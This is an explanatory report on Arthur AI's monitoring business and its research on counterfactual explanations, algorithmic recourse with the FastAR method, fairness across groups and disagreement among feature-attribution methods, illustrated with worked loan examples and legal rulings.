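# Arthur AI's research on explainability, fairness and counterfactual explanations

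## The company, its researchers and the problems they studied

Arthur AI, usually called Arthur, is a New York company that sells software for monitoring machine-learning models. The software checks how accurate a model is while in use, whether its input data have changed and how it treats different groups of people. From 2020 the company's staff, together with visiting students and university colleagues, also published research on two problems that arise in monitoring: how to explain a single decision by a model too complicated to follow, and how to correct decisions that favour one group over another. Their best-known publication is a 2020 review of counterfactual explanations, which are statements such as "had your income been $4,000 higher, the bank would have lent to you".

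Adam Wenchel, Arthur's chief executive, got the idea for the company at the American bank Capital One, which had bought his security start-up Anax and then put him in charge of its AI team. The bank used machine learning to judge creditworthiness, a heavily regulated activity, so Wenchel's team built a system to monitor its models for bias and other failures, according to a December 2020 account by Index Ventures, an early investor in Arthur. He left to build a company that would meet the same need. Homebrew (2019), another investor, introduced the rest of the founding team at the public launch in December 2019: Priscilla Alexander, who had led AI projects with Wenchel at Capital One; Liz O'Sullivan, an advocate of responsible AI with a commercial background; and John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland.

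Sources differ slightly on the founding year. The University of Maryland's *Adventures in AI* (2025), a profile of Wenchel, gives 2019, while the company directory Employbl's *Arthur AI* gives 2018. Index Ventures first invested two years before December 2020, and a career profile, Stackforce's *John Dickerson*, dates the start of his job at Arthur to March 2019. The company probably secured its funding around the end of 2018 and began substantial work in 2019.

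### One loan applicant

Most of the research concerns decisions like those Wenchel's team had monitored at Capital One. An invented example introduces the vocabulary. A woman applies to a bank for a car loan. She reports an income of $38,000, debts of $9,000, four years in her present job and an age of 31. Each item is a feature. The bank's model, trained on records of past borrowers, uses her features to calculate a score of 0.57, her estimated chance of repaying. The bank accepts applicants who score at or above its decision threshold of 0.60, so it turns her down. If x is her list of features, s(x) her score and t the threshold, the bank lends when s(x) ≥ t. A model that assigns cases to classes, here accept and reject, is a classifier.

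A lender chooses the threshold separately from the score. A lender that wanted to grow could use the same model, set t at 0.50 and lend her the money.

Suppose someone outside the bank wants to examine the refusal. With black-box access, that person can submit any form to the model and read the score, but cannot see how the model calculated it. If the examiner raises the applicant's income by $4,000 to $42,000, changes nothing else and gets a score of 0.61, the examiner knows that the applicant would have got the loan with the higher income.

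In 2020, Arthur sold lenders software for monitoring their models, but it did not supply the models or make the lending decisions. Arthur's sales deck from that June, *Take Control of your AI Operations* (2020), shows how the software worked. The customer installed a small program beside its models, which the deck calls an "agent" (unrelated to the AI agents of recent years). This program sent data about the models' activity to a central platform for analysis, and the customer's staff viewed the results on screen or imported them into their own software. Data scientists could use the platform to find faults, and compliance officers could use it to keep an audit trail. Arthur grouped the functions under performance, explainability and bias detection.

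Arthur had an obvious argument for selling performance monitoring that summer. Models had learned from data that predated the pandemic, and people's behavior had since changed abruptly, a problem the industry calls drift. In a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the deck, Wenchel said some customers' models were drifting at about 20 times the usual rate. The figure comes from a vendor, but an increase is plausible. Arthur had about 20 business customers at the time. The health insurer Humana had just begun a trial on two models, one predicting which members might run short of food and the other which might be lonely. Arthur's software was to identify the models that were drifting most, and Humana's programmers would then adjust them by hand. Work-Bench, also an investor, later counted three of the five largest American banks and the Department of Defense among Arthur's customers.

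The woman with the car loan wants to know why the model decided against her, which a drift alarm cannot show. A feature attribution scores how much each feature influenced the output. It might show that her debts lowered her score more than her age did. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the model would have made the opposite decision. Sahil Verma, a doctoral student who worked on counterfactuals at Arthur, conceded in a 2020 interview with the company that they may not show why or how a model reached its output. Verma considered them useful because a person can act on them and because they do not depend on a model's internals, so they work however complex the model is.

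Counterfactual explanations depend on the suggested change being possible. Verma gave the example of a loan applicant who learns that a higher degree would secure the loan. The degree takes years, so the applicant's age must rise too, and a sound explanation has to account for that. A search that looks only for the smallest change that flips the decision might propose "decrease your age by 17 months". Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for explanations limited to changes the person could make.

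The other question behind the research is whether the model treats groups fairly. Answering it requires comparing many decisions, for instance the share of women and the share of men whom the bank accepts, rather than examining one refusal. A bank that checks for fairness at one threshold learns little about fairness at another. Two groups may have the same acceptance rate at 0.60 and very different rates at 0.75, if one group's scores cluster just above 0.60 while the other's are spread out.

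Verma doubted that explanation and fairness should be treated as one subject, as they often are, since a very fair model may be impossible to explain and a model that anyone can follow may be unfair. In practice, Arthur's research followed two lines, with partly different people working on each.

### The researchers and the fellows

Dickerson was the senior academic. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, he joined the Maryland faculty in August 2016 and built a lab of more than a dozen researchers, according to The Org's *John Dickerson*, a profile from his years at the company, when he was on leave from the university. He studied market design, especially kidney exchange, in which an algorithm matches patients who have willing but incompatible donors with other such pairs. He and Wenchel were probably connected through Maryland, where Wenchel had studied and had chaired the computer science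 department's advisory board since 2017.

Keegan Hines, the vice president of machine learning, had worked with Wenchel at Capital One. He had a doctorate in neuroscience, taught statistics and machine learning at Georgetown University and helped found a conference on machine learning in information security. According to George Mason University's *Keegan Hines*, a biography from the same period, he led product development on Arthur's platform. He also helped write the papers, so in principle the research had a short path to the product.

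Verma was a first-year doctoral student at the University of Washington when he read about Arthur in a blog post in January 2020 and wrote to the company. He already had a well-cited paper on competing definitions of fairness, but Arthur had him work on explainability. He expected the results to matter most in criminal justice and lending, where the data come as tables rather than images or sound. He also said in the interview that an idea he had proposed in a meeting one day was on Arthur's platform the next. He did not identify the idea, so the anecdote suggests that the company was small and quick but does not show that any particular method reached customers.

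Verma came as a research fellow. Arthur's web page *Research & Development*, still up in September 2025, describes the fellowship as a programme in which junior researchers spent a summer or a semester at the company, working toward "public dissemination of a research result". Outsiders can examine so much of the work because Arthur asked its fellows for publications.

Most of the other fellows worked on fairness. Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, a doctoral student at Brown University with an undergraduate degree from Maryland, spent the summers of 2021 and 2022 at Arthur. In the company's *Meet Our Summer 2022 Research Fellows* (2022), he described the problem he had worked on in his first summer. One developer builds a model, and several clients use it for the same kind of prediction in slightly different ways, all wanting fair results. This resembles the threshold problem described above, from the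 position of a firm that supplies credit scores to many banks. His approach used optimal transport, a mathematical method for reshaping one distribution into another with the least total movement.

Angelina Wang of Princeton and Lizzie Kumar, also of Brown, worked on algorithmic bias and on how regulators might evaluate models. Namrata Mukhija, who had studied at New York University, was interested in fairness in language technology. Michelle Bao of Stanford, who arrived in 2022, had co-written *It's COMPASlicated*. The paper criticizes fairness researchers, who rely on a few standard data sets, for using criminal-justice data sets as test material without considering how the justice system produced them.

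Not everyone in the 2022 group worked mainly on fairness. Avi Schwarzschild, a Maryland doctoral student, studied the security and privacy of neural networks. Naveen Durvasula, an undergraduate at Berkeley, worked on economics and optimization and wanted to find problems "important enough that people might be willing to pay for a solution". Bao had not yet settled on a topic when the interviews appeared in June. The fellows seem to have had considerable freedom to choose what they worked on.

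### Whose papers they are

Dickerson had two employers and the fellows kept their university affiliations, so their names on a paper do not show whose research it was. Three labels help make the distinction.

In this report, an Arthur paper is one written entirely by the company's staff or fellows. One example is Verma, Hines and Dickerson's paper on an algorithm that generates recourse as a series of steps, which ML Anthology lists under the 2022 conference of the AAAI, a major AI society. A joint paper also has at least one university author who held no post at Arthur. The review of counterfactual explanations is joint because Chirag Shah, one of Verma's doctoral supervisors in Seattle, is an author. A Maryland paper comes from Dickerson's university lab without Arthur's involvement, and the kidney-exchange research is the clearest example. AI Engineer's conference biography, *John Dickerson*,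 also separates his market-design research from his work at Arthur.

Some papers are harder to classify. Dickerson was already one of Durvasula's academic advisers before the fellowship, when Durvasula was working on kidney exchange, so the two could have produced either an Arthur paper or a Maryland one. Verma's website, *Sahil Verma*, lists a paper written with Dickerson, Shah and two others on a method of recourse for people whose work appears in recommender systems. Its author list alone doesn't show how to classify it, so the affiliations printed on the paper are needed. Some of the fellows' work fits none of the labels. Verma wrote his paper on removing biased training data with two other academics, and Bao joined the *COMPASlicated* project while an intern at the American Civil Liberties Union.

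### From models to agents

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies wanted help with language models, so Arthur released Shield, a "firewall" for these models, and Bench, a free tool for comparing them. By May 2024, according to Arthur's *The AI Delivery Engine*, the company offered protection against private data leaks, invented facts, toxic language and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. It still sold monitoring for models that work on tables, images and text.

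Arthur next moved into agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, with little supervision. In July 2025 it began selling its platform through Amazon's new marketplace for agents, where it presented itself as a provider of continuous evaluations and guardrails (Arthur, 2025). That year it also published the code of its evaluation engine and launched a product that searches a company's systems for agents and keeps an inventory of them. In its review of 2025, Arthur summed up the change as "From Model Monitoring to Agentic Governance". Its home page that November still listed classifiers, data drift and accuracy measures alongside the newer items.

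A year later the emphasis had moved further. On its home page of 16 November 2026, Arthur sells "AI governance for everyone", which includes finding agents, enforcing policies on them, blocking misuse as it happens, evaluating output and controlling cost. Arthur still supports traditional machine learning, but the page does not mention explainability or fairness. Arthur's *July 2026 Release Notes* (2026) mostly cover who in an organisation may manage which policies and running experiments on prompts and agents. Its *August 2026 Release Notes* (2026) mostly cover deployment and tracing what an application did step by step. A bank that signed up today would mostly be buying control over its chatbots and agents, and monitoring its credit model would be one use among several.

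The researchers have moved on too. Dickerson stepped down as chief scientist in March 2025 to become chief executive of Mozilla.ai, the AI company of the organisation behind the Firefox browser. He remained an adviser to Arthur, according to his Stackforce profile. That August he told SiliconANGLE (2025) about a planned product that would let office staff build agents by giving instructions in ordinary language. He still headed Mozilla.ai in September 2026, and AI Council's biography of him for a 2026 conference described his Maryland professorship as a former post. Hines has since published with Microsoft researchers who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Verma was still a doctoral student at Washington in October 2025, by then mainly interested in AI safety and security, and a March 2026 profile, Stackforce's *Sahil Verma*, lists him as a doctoral candidate.

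The September 2025 page is a poor guide to the state of the research group because it still listed Dickerson as chief scientist half a year after he had left the job. Arthur's *Our Team* page from May 2026 is a better guide. The 17 people on it are the chief executive, the chief technology officer and staff in engineering, product, growth and operations. Wenchel is the only one of the four founders left, and there are no research staff or fellows. The page may be incomplete and doesn't prove that the programme has closed, but nothing from 2026 indicates that a research group or fellowship is still running. In the page's introduction, Arthur still promised customers "explainability, and bias mitigation".

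## The review of counterfactual explanations

Philosophers and psychologists had studied counterfactuals for decades before Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell brought them into machine learning in 2017 with their paper *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Other researchers then published new algorithms so quickly that it became hard to compare them. Verma, Hines and Dickerson wrote their review to help "organize and keep up with the research", as Hines explains in *Counterfactual Explanations*, a note on his website. They treated the algorithms as variations on one optimization problem and assessed each one against the same list of desirable properties.

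### The optimization problem

*An Overview of Counterfactual Explainability*, Arthur AI's blog post introducing the review, uses the example of a loan applicant with liquid assets of $10,000, debts of $50,000 and an annual income of $45,000. In thousands of dollars, the applicant's features are x = (10, 50, 45). The lender's classifier, f, rejects x. A counterfactual is any other list of features, x′, that f would accept. The post gives two, in which the applicant either cuts the debt to $25,000 or raises the assets to $20,000.

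Many other changes would also work, so an algorithm needs a way to choose. Wachter and colleagues chose the smallest change:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here y′ is the output the applicant wants and d measures the distance between the real case and the altered one. In practice they solved a softer version, in which f returns a score and y′ is a target score:

minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

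The first part penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the real case. The weight λ sets their relative importance. When λ is small, the best answer, the one with the lowest total penalty, changes almost nothing and is still rejected. The algorithm therefore raises λ until the best answer is close enough to the target.

The blog post does not give the lender's rule, so suppose the lender accepts anyone for whom 2.5 × assets − debt + income is at least 45. The applicant scores 25 − 50 + 45 = 20. Cutting debt by 25 or raising assets by 10 would bring the score to exactly 45. If d adds up the dollar changes, the change in assets is smaller, so the algorithm recommends saving.

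But saving a dollar may be harder than paying off a dollar of debt. Wachter and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the median. Suppose the deviation is 25 for debt and 5 for assets. The debt change now has a distance of 25/25 = 1 and the assets change has a distance of 10/5 = 2, so the algorithm advises the applicant to pay off debt. The advice differs only because a programmer chose a different d, since the applicant and the model are the same. Researchers have not settled on one choice. Some of the reviewed papers divide by the median absolute deviation and others by the feature's full range.

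The answer also depends on how distance is measured. Straight-line distance, which squares the changes before adding them, gives a third answer under the same rule: raise assets by about $7,600, cut debt by about $3,000 and raise income by about $3,000. On that measure the combined change is smaller than the assets change alone (8.7 against 10), but the applicant now has to do three things, and most people would rather do one. Many algorithms therefore add a sparsity penalty, g(x′ − x), which grows with the number of features changed or with the sum of the changes. Others find a counterfactual first, then return features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest relative change, for as long as the decision stays reversed.

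Two further additions keep the advice realistic. The first limits the search to a set A of changes that the person could make, which rules out a new birthplace. A credit score is an awkward case because it can change, but only as a result of changes in other features such as income. The second is a penalty, l(x′; X), for straying from the training data X. If the lender has never seen anyone with the suggested combination of assets, debt and income, the model's verdict on that combination is mostly a guess. One algorithm, FACE, avoids the problem by inventing no new cases at all. It searches for the shortest path through existing records to a person whom the model accepts. With all these parts in place, the problem becomes:

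minimize over x′ in A, maximize over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X)

Causality is harder to write as a penalty, because changing one feature can change others. Suppose the applicant follows the advice to reduce debt and uses all $10,000 of savings to do it. Assets fall to 0 and debt to 40, so the score is 0 − 40 + 45 = 5, which is worse than before. The advice was right only if assets stayed the same. To catch this, an algorithm needs a causal graph (a diagram of which features affect which others) and preferably equations for the size of each effect. It can then work out all the consequences of an action before running the model.

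### How 29 algorithms measured up

The 2020 version of the review covers 39 papers that appeared before the end of July that year. Its authors started from five papers that colleagues had recommended, followed the references and then searched two academic search engines. Arthur AI described all 39 papers as proposing algorithms, but the review's main table has only 29 rows. Several of the other papers discuss counterfactuals without offering a new way to generate them. Counting the entries in that table gives these totals:

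| Property | Algorithms that have it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Tries to change few features | 18 |
| Can work with black-box access | 12 |
| Keeps suggestions close to the training data | 11 |
| Considers which features a person can change | 10 |
| Can offer several counterfactuals to one person | 8 |
| Takes causal relations into account | 3 |
| Amortized (no fresh optimization for each new person) | 1 |

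No algorithm had more than five of the seven properties. Dandl and colleagues' method had five, including black-box access, but it ignores causal relations and needs a new optimization for each person. The one amortized method, by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, also had five. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress cases and rebuild them, to turn rejected cases into accepted ones. After training, it can produce several counterfactuals for any new applicant almost immediately. It also handles causal relations, even when the causal graph is incomplete. However, it does not try to keep the number of changes small, and it needs the model's gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature), which an outsider with black-box access does not have.

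Neither of the other two causal methods works with black-box access either. This was a problem for Arthur, which monitored its customers' models. A monitoring company would want explanations that are quick, realistic and independent of a model's internals, and in 2020 no method in the table offered all three. Verma, Hines and Dickerson designed their own algorithm, FastAR, to address this gap.

The table is more useful for ruling methods out than for choosing the best one. An algorithm gets a "yes" for closeness to the training data if it has any mechanism for keeping its suggestions close, however well that mechanism works. The review does not compare the algorithms on the same data, but it lists measures that other researchers used, such as the share of suggestions that change the decision, the average size of the change and the time needed to find it. All of these measures are calculated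 by computer. The review describes a user study as the gold standard, because the explanations are meant to give people advice they can act on, and reports that none of the collected papers had run one.

### What remained unsolved

The review ends with 15 research challenges. Some concern presentation, such as better visualization. A few could make a counterfactual useless or harmful to the person who relies on it.

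One problem is that models change. According to a figure cited in the review, banks and card companies update their models every 12 to 18 months, but nearly all the algorithms assume that the model stays the same. The applicant in the example might need two years to pay off $25,000. If the lender raises its cut-off from 45 to 50 in that time, the applicant will return with a score of 45 and be rejected again, despite having made every change the explanation listed.

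A counterfactual can also fail while the model stays the same. Counterfactuals are mathematically very similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters very slightly to fool a model. An algorithm that looks for the smallest change may find a spot where the classifier accepts people for no good reason, rather than a change that would make the applicant more creditworthy. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, reported that recent work had exposed "severe issues" with the robustness of the leading methods.

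Counterfactuals can also pass on a model's bias. Ustun, Spangher and Liu measured how difficult it was for men and women to make the changes that would reverse a decision, and found a significant difference. Two rejected applicants may both receive valid explanations, but one may need to make only a small change while the other needs years of saving. The distance could also be shorter for one group because of the choice of distance function d, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than the review suggests.

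The lack of causal knowledge is probably the hardest difficulty to overcome. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning: Challenges Revisited*, a short workshop paper (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2021), put it first in a new list of 12 challenges. Most data sets are snapshots. They may show that people with higher incomes have less debt, but not what happens to a person's debt when their income rises. No algorithm can recover the complete causal graph from such data alone. Verma and colleagues thought that records of how individuals changed over time would help, and that even a partial graph would be enough for meaningful advice.

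The 2021 paper is more candid than the first version about how businesses use counterfactuals. Arthur had predicted in a blog post that counterfactuals would be "a long-lasting part" of the toolkit for explaining models. A few months later, drawing on their experience at the company, the same researchers wrote that industry had not yet widely adopted them, and tried to explain why. Seven of the 12 obstacles they list come from the review. The new ones include the lack of an agreed vocabulary and the question of what a counterfactual means for a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class.

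The researchers also found a privacy problem with one of their earlier proposals. The review had recommended an interactive service that applicants could return to for updated advice as their circumstances changed. But a person who can query a model many times can infer information about the people in its training data. A lender would have to help applicants while preventing others from extracting this information with the same kind of questions.

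### From workshop paper to journal article

The review first appeared in October 2020. That December it was part of a workshop on surveys and retrospectives at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It won the best paper award, and the prize included a graphics card, according to Verma's CV. A note in the paper assigns the resulting intellectual property to Arthur.

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong et al., 2024), the final version of the review, covers more than 350 papers, about nine times as many as the original. Varich Boonsanong, Minh Hoang and Chirag Shah had joined the three original authors, which turned an Arthur paper into a joint one. The new title adds recourse, reflecting a shift in the field toward advice that people can carry out. *ACM Computing Surveys*, a leading journal for reviews in computer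 science, published the 42-page article in its December 2024 issue.

By then other researchers had been citing the review for four years. Verma's CV from early 2024 lists more than 500 citations for it, compared with more than 1,100 for his older paper on definitions of fairness. Most of those 500 must refer to the preprint, since the journal version did not yet exist. But the CV already lists the review under its new title and with all six authors, so an expanded preprint was circulating before the journal article came out. A citation from before 2024 may therefore refer to either the small survey or the large one. The difference matters because the low count of causal methods in the 29-row table describes the field in the summer of 2020 and is a poor guide to what is available now.

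### Do counterfactuals help people?

Supporters of counterfactual explanations often make the psychological argument that people naturally ask what would have happened if things had gone differently, so an explanation in that form should be easy to understand. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs testing on the explanations that algorithms produce. In 2021 Keane, Kenny and colleagues, in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, looked at 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users.

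That is better than the zero in Arthur's review, partly because Keane and colleagues covered more papers and a later period. Still, for about four in five methods, nobody had checked whether a person could use the output. Researchers relied on distance instead, assuming that a nearer counterfactual is easier to reach. The loan example shows that this assumption is weak, because "nearer" can mean saving $10,000 or paying off $25,000, depending on the units.

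The review had made much the same complaint and listed user studies as one of its 15 challenges, so the criticism applies more to the algorithms than to the review. Later experiments have not settled the matter in favour of counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) published a user study titled *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan raised a deeper objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argued that these explanations work only if four assumptions hold, which usually go unstated. A change in a feature must correspond to something a person can do. The training data alone must be enough to compare how hard different features are to change. The features must matter only to the decision at hand, and the model must be stable over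 time.

The review adopts part of this paper's argument. One of the challenges it lists is that an explanation should also tell people what must not change. In its example, an applicant is told that a higher income would secure the loan, moves to a better-paid job and is rejected again, because the model also counts years with the same employer and that number has reset to zero. The challenges on changing models and personal preferences address two more of the paper's objections, at least as plans for research.

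Other parts of the argument are harder to turn into a research plan. Any rejected applicant has many possible counterfactuals, and the lender decides which to disclose. It could choose the one that is easiest for the applicant, or the one that sells another of its products. Offering several different counterfactuals reduces this power but does not remove it, because the lender still chooses them. Barocas and colleagues also saw a conflict with privacy. To know which change would be easiest for an applicant, the lender has to learn about their family, health and plans, which many applicants would rather not disclose. A better optimizer cannot resolve either problem, because someone still has to decide whose interests d should represent.

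### Whether counterfactuals suit the law

The review's abstract links counterfactuals to "established legal doctrine in many countries" and presents this as a reason for banks and hospitals to use them. Its appendix on the law is more careful and says it is unclear whether any particular technique meets the legal requirements. Counterfactuals fit the European Union's rules better than those of the United States.

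An American lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice giving the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders that use scoring systems can find those reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. Suppose accepted applicants average $14,000 in assets, $30,000 in debt and $55,000 in income. Under the invented rule, the applicant in the example falls 10 points short of them on assets, 20 on debt and 10 on income, so debt is the main reason for the refusal. A counterfactual found by measuring distance in plain dollars would increase the applicant's assets and leave the debt unchanged.

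A principal reason identifies what counted most against the applicant, whereas a counterfactual identifies one way to get a different decision. The two may coincide, but they don't have to. The first of the 15 challenges listed in the review is that counterfactuals do not show which feature was the principal reason for a decision. This weakens the claim in the review's abstract, at least for American lending. A counterfactual could still be a useful addition to the notice, since the regulation does not require lenders to tell applicants how to improve their chances.

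In Europe, the question reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

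The judgment gives counterfactuals some support. According to the CJEU's press release, it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a definition of a counterfactual explanation. The court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling CK which change would have secured the contract might have gone some way toward meeting the court's test.

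The court offered this kind of information as one possibility among others, though, and the duty itself is broader. In the central passage, quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the court requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, notes that the person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. "With $10,000 more in assets you would have got the loan" reveals only one feature that the model used, so a company that gave only that sentence would probably not have done enough.

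The judgment also weakens one of the reasons Wachter and colleagues gave for proposing counterfactuals, which was that a company could provide them without revealing how its model works, and so without exposing its trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's right to know.

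## Generating recourse and making explanations agree

Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, aimed to build the quick, realistic, black-box method that their review had found missing. They also objected that the usual advice gives applicants an end state, such as a higher income and a smaller debt, as if they could reach it in one step. Their algorithm, FastAR, plans the changes one step at a time.

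They had some evidence that people would prefer this. In a 2021 experiment by Singh and colleagues, 54 participants each considered 15 scenarios and generally preferred a series of steps to one-shot advice.

### Recourse as a series of moves

FastAR treats recourse as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions. The state is a person's list of features. An action changes a feature, a transition function determines the next state, and a reward function awards or deducts points. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Training searches for the policy that earns the most points.

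The paper's smallest example has two features, a and b, each with a value of 0, 1 or 2. The classifier accepts only the state (2,2). Each action raises or lowers one feature by 1 and subtracts one point from the total. Someone who starts at (0,1) has to raise a twice and b once, which takes three actions. A fourth action, of any kind, then leads from (2,2) to a final state and adds 10 points, for a total of 10 − 4 = 6. Taking an unnecessary step and reversing it would reduce the total to 4. The order of the three necessary changes doesn't affect the total.

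The order of actions starts to matter once the transitions include facts about the world. In a second version of the example, a is an age group and b is a level of education. Neither can fall, and because studying takes time, each rise in education has a 50% chance of moving the person into the next age group. Someone at (0,1) who studies first reaches (2,2) in two actions if studying also moves them up an age group and three if it doesn't, for an average of 2.5. Waiting until the oldest age group to study always takes three.

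The best plan can change again when unrealistic states are penalized. The training data may contain nobody in the youngest group with the highest level of education, so another of the paper's examples adds a five-point penalty for passing through that state. If the same penalty applied here, studying first would have a 50% chance of incurring it. Waiting until the next age group and then studying would be better, because it also takes 2.5 actions on average and avoids the penalty.

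On real data, the reward for each action has three parts:

reward = −(cost of the action) − w × (distance from the nearest training case) + success

The weight w sets how much realism counts. The policy receives 100 points for success. Until then, it receives the classifier's estimated probability of acceptance, a number between 0 and 1, so that it is rewarded for progress. FastAR can use this partial reward only if the model outputs probabilities as well as decisions. If an action would break a rule, for example by making someone younger, the state stays the same. Otherwise the algorithm makes the change and updates any features that depend on it. For these updates, it can use full causal equations or, where nobody has them, simple rules such as "more education means greater age".

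The methods that follow Wachter and colleagues start a new search for every applicant, whereas FastAR searches in advance, during training. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries actions on many cases, checks the classifier's response and adjusts a neural network toward the actions that earned higher rewards. For a new applicant, the network takes the features as input and returns an action, then repeats this with the updated features until the classifier accepts. Each step takes a tiny fraction of a second.

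### The test on three data sets

Verma and colleagues tested FastAR on German Credit, Adult Income and Credit Default, three public data sets with between 13 and 23 features. For each they trained a small neural network as the classifier and requested recourse for people it had rejected. German Credit is small, so its 257 cases include some from the training data. These are the results for FastAR and some of its competitors on that data set:

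| Method | Valid recourse | Features changed | Causal rules obeyed | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAR | 97.3% | 1.22 | 100% | 0.07 |
| Greedy search | 49.8% | 1.81 | 100% | 4.59 |
| DiCE-Random | 100% | 1.93 | 93.4% | 0.17 |
| DiCE-VAE | 77.8% | 10.12 | 5.0% | 0.15 |
| MACE (logistic regression) | 100% | 1.99 | 97.1% | 38.45 |
| MACE (random forest) | 100% | 2.64 | 74.2% | 101.29 |

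FastAR found valid recourse for 250 of the 257 people. DiCE-VAE, the amortized method by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, was nearly as fast, but its advice changed about ten features and usually broke the rules. MACE always succeeded but took hundreds of times as long. It was too slow to run on the neural network, so the researchers tested it on simpler classifiers, which rejected 210 and 287 people. The comparison with MACE therefore reflects differences between the models as well as the methods.

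The times also leave out FastAR's training. If training took an hour, FastAR would save that much time after fewer than 100 applicants compared with the faster version of MACE, but only after about 36,000 compared with DiCE-Random. A large bank might reach 36,000 applicants quickly, but a small lender might replace its model and have to retrain FastAR before then.

DiCE-Random is the more serious competitor, since it found recourse for everyone in all three data sets and needs no training. But FastAR gave better advice. DiCE-Random's changes to numerical features were about three times as large as FastAR's on German Credit, and the gap was far wider on Credit Default. FastAR's perfect score for obeying rules is weaker evidence in its favor, because Verma and colleagues built the rules into it, while most of the competitors received at most a list of features that cannot change.

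It is harder to tell whether planning ahead helped. The greedy search takes whichever action earns the most points immediately. On Adult Income, it found recourse for 97.7% of people, compared with 100% for FastAR, and its changes were just as small. Planning seems to have mattered more on the other two data sets, where the greedy search failed in a third to a half of cases.

Even there, the plans were simple. FastAR changed an average of 1.22 features on German Credit, 1.008 on Credit Default and 1.00 on Adult Income. Since valid recourse changes at least one feature, no more than 22% of the German Credit plans can have changed two or more, and almost none did on the other data sets. A plan could still have several steps, such as raising savings repeatedly, because the measure counts only the features that differ between the start and the end. On Adult Income, FastAR did not change the categorical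 features, so it almost certainly never recommended more education. The rule linking education to age, which illustrates the method well, was therefore hardly used. The experiments support FastAR as a fast way to find small, permissible changes, but they barely test whether it can plan a sequence of several different changes.

### Bad luck and competition

FastAR can represent uncertain outcomes, but it looks for the policy with the best average outcome. Wu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) objected in *SafeAR* that a good average can hide a small chance of a very bad one. In their example, a rejected applicant could change jobs, which has an expected time of 1.5 months, or study part-time and then save, which has an expected time of 2.2 months. A method that minimizes expected time recommends changing jobs, even though this leaves the applicant unemployed one time in ten.

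SafeAR, developed at the University of Michigan and the bank J.P. Morgan, subtracts a penalty for unpredictability:

value = average reward − β × standard deviation of the reward

When β is 0, the goal is the same as FastAR's, and a higher β produces more cautious advice. For one German Credit applicant, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the average cost from 2.48 to 2.81, but the cost the applicant had a 95% chance of staying within fell from 7 to 5. Across all 281 people tested, the change was much smaller. Wu and colleagues chose the costs and odds from general knowledge, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't measure the risk real applicants face. They also found that women in the Adult Income data faced higher costs than men in bad cases, even though each action had the same cost and odds for both.

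Advice can also fail because other people follow it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) showed that applicants can themselves push up a lender's cut-off when places are limited. Suppose four people compete for two places and the cut-off is 0.51. The two who lose follow advice that raises their scores to 0.51, then reapply alongside two newcomers. One newcomer has a higher score, so one of the reapplicants loses again.

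In the team's simulations, when standard methods aimed at the last cut-off, only about 40% of the people who carried out the advice and reapplied were successful. Ceccon and colleagues trained one policy to predict the score an applicant would need and another to find an easy way to reach it. This made the advice much more reliable but harder to follow, especially if it had to remain valid for five rounds. They did not test FastAR, which would have the same weakness as the standard methods in this setting because it stops as soon as a fixed classifier accepts. That weakness matters less to a lender that will approve everyone above a set score.

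### When explanations disagree

Most companies that explain their models use feature attributions rather than recourse. The software package for SHAP, one such method, had more than six million downloads in a month in early 2023. Different attribution methods often give different answers about the same decision, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022.

An invented model shows how this happens. It adds one point for every $1,000 of income up to $40,000 and subtracts half a point for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant earns $45,000 and owes $20,000. The gradient method measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. A little more income would not change this applicant's score, so the gradient method ranks debt first. Integrated gradients averages the response along a path, here from zero income and debt to the applicant's actual figures. Income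 adds points along the path until it reaches $40,000, so its average response is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for debt, and this method ranks income first. Both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. They would agree if the model were linear.

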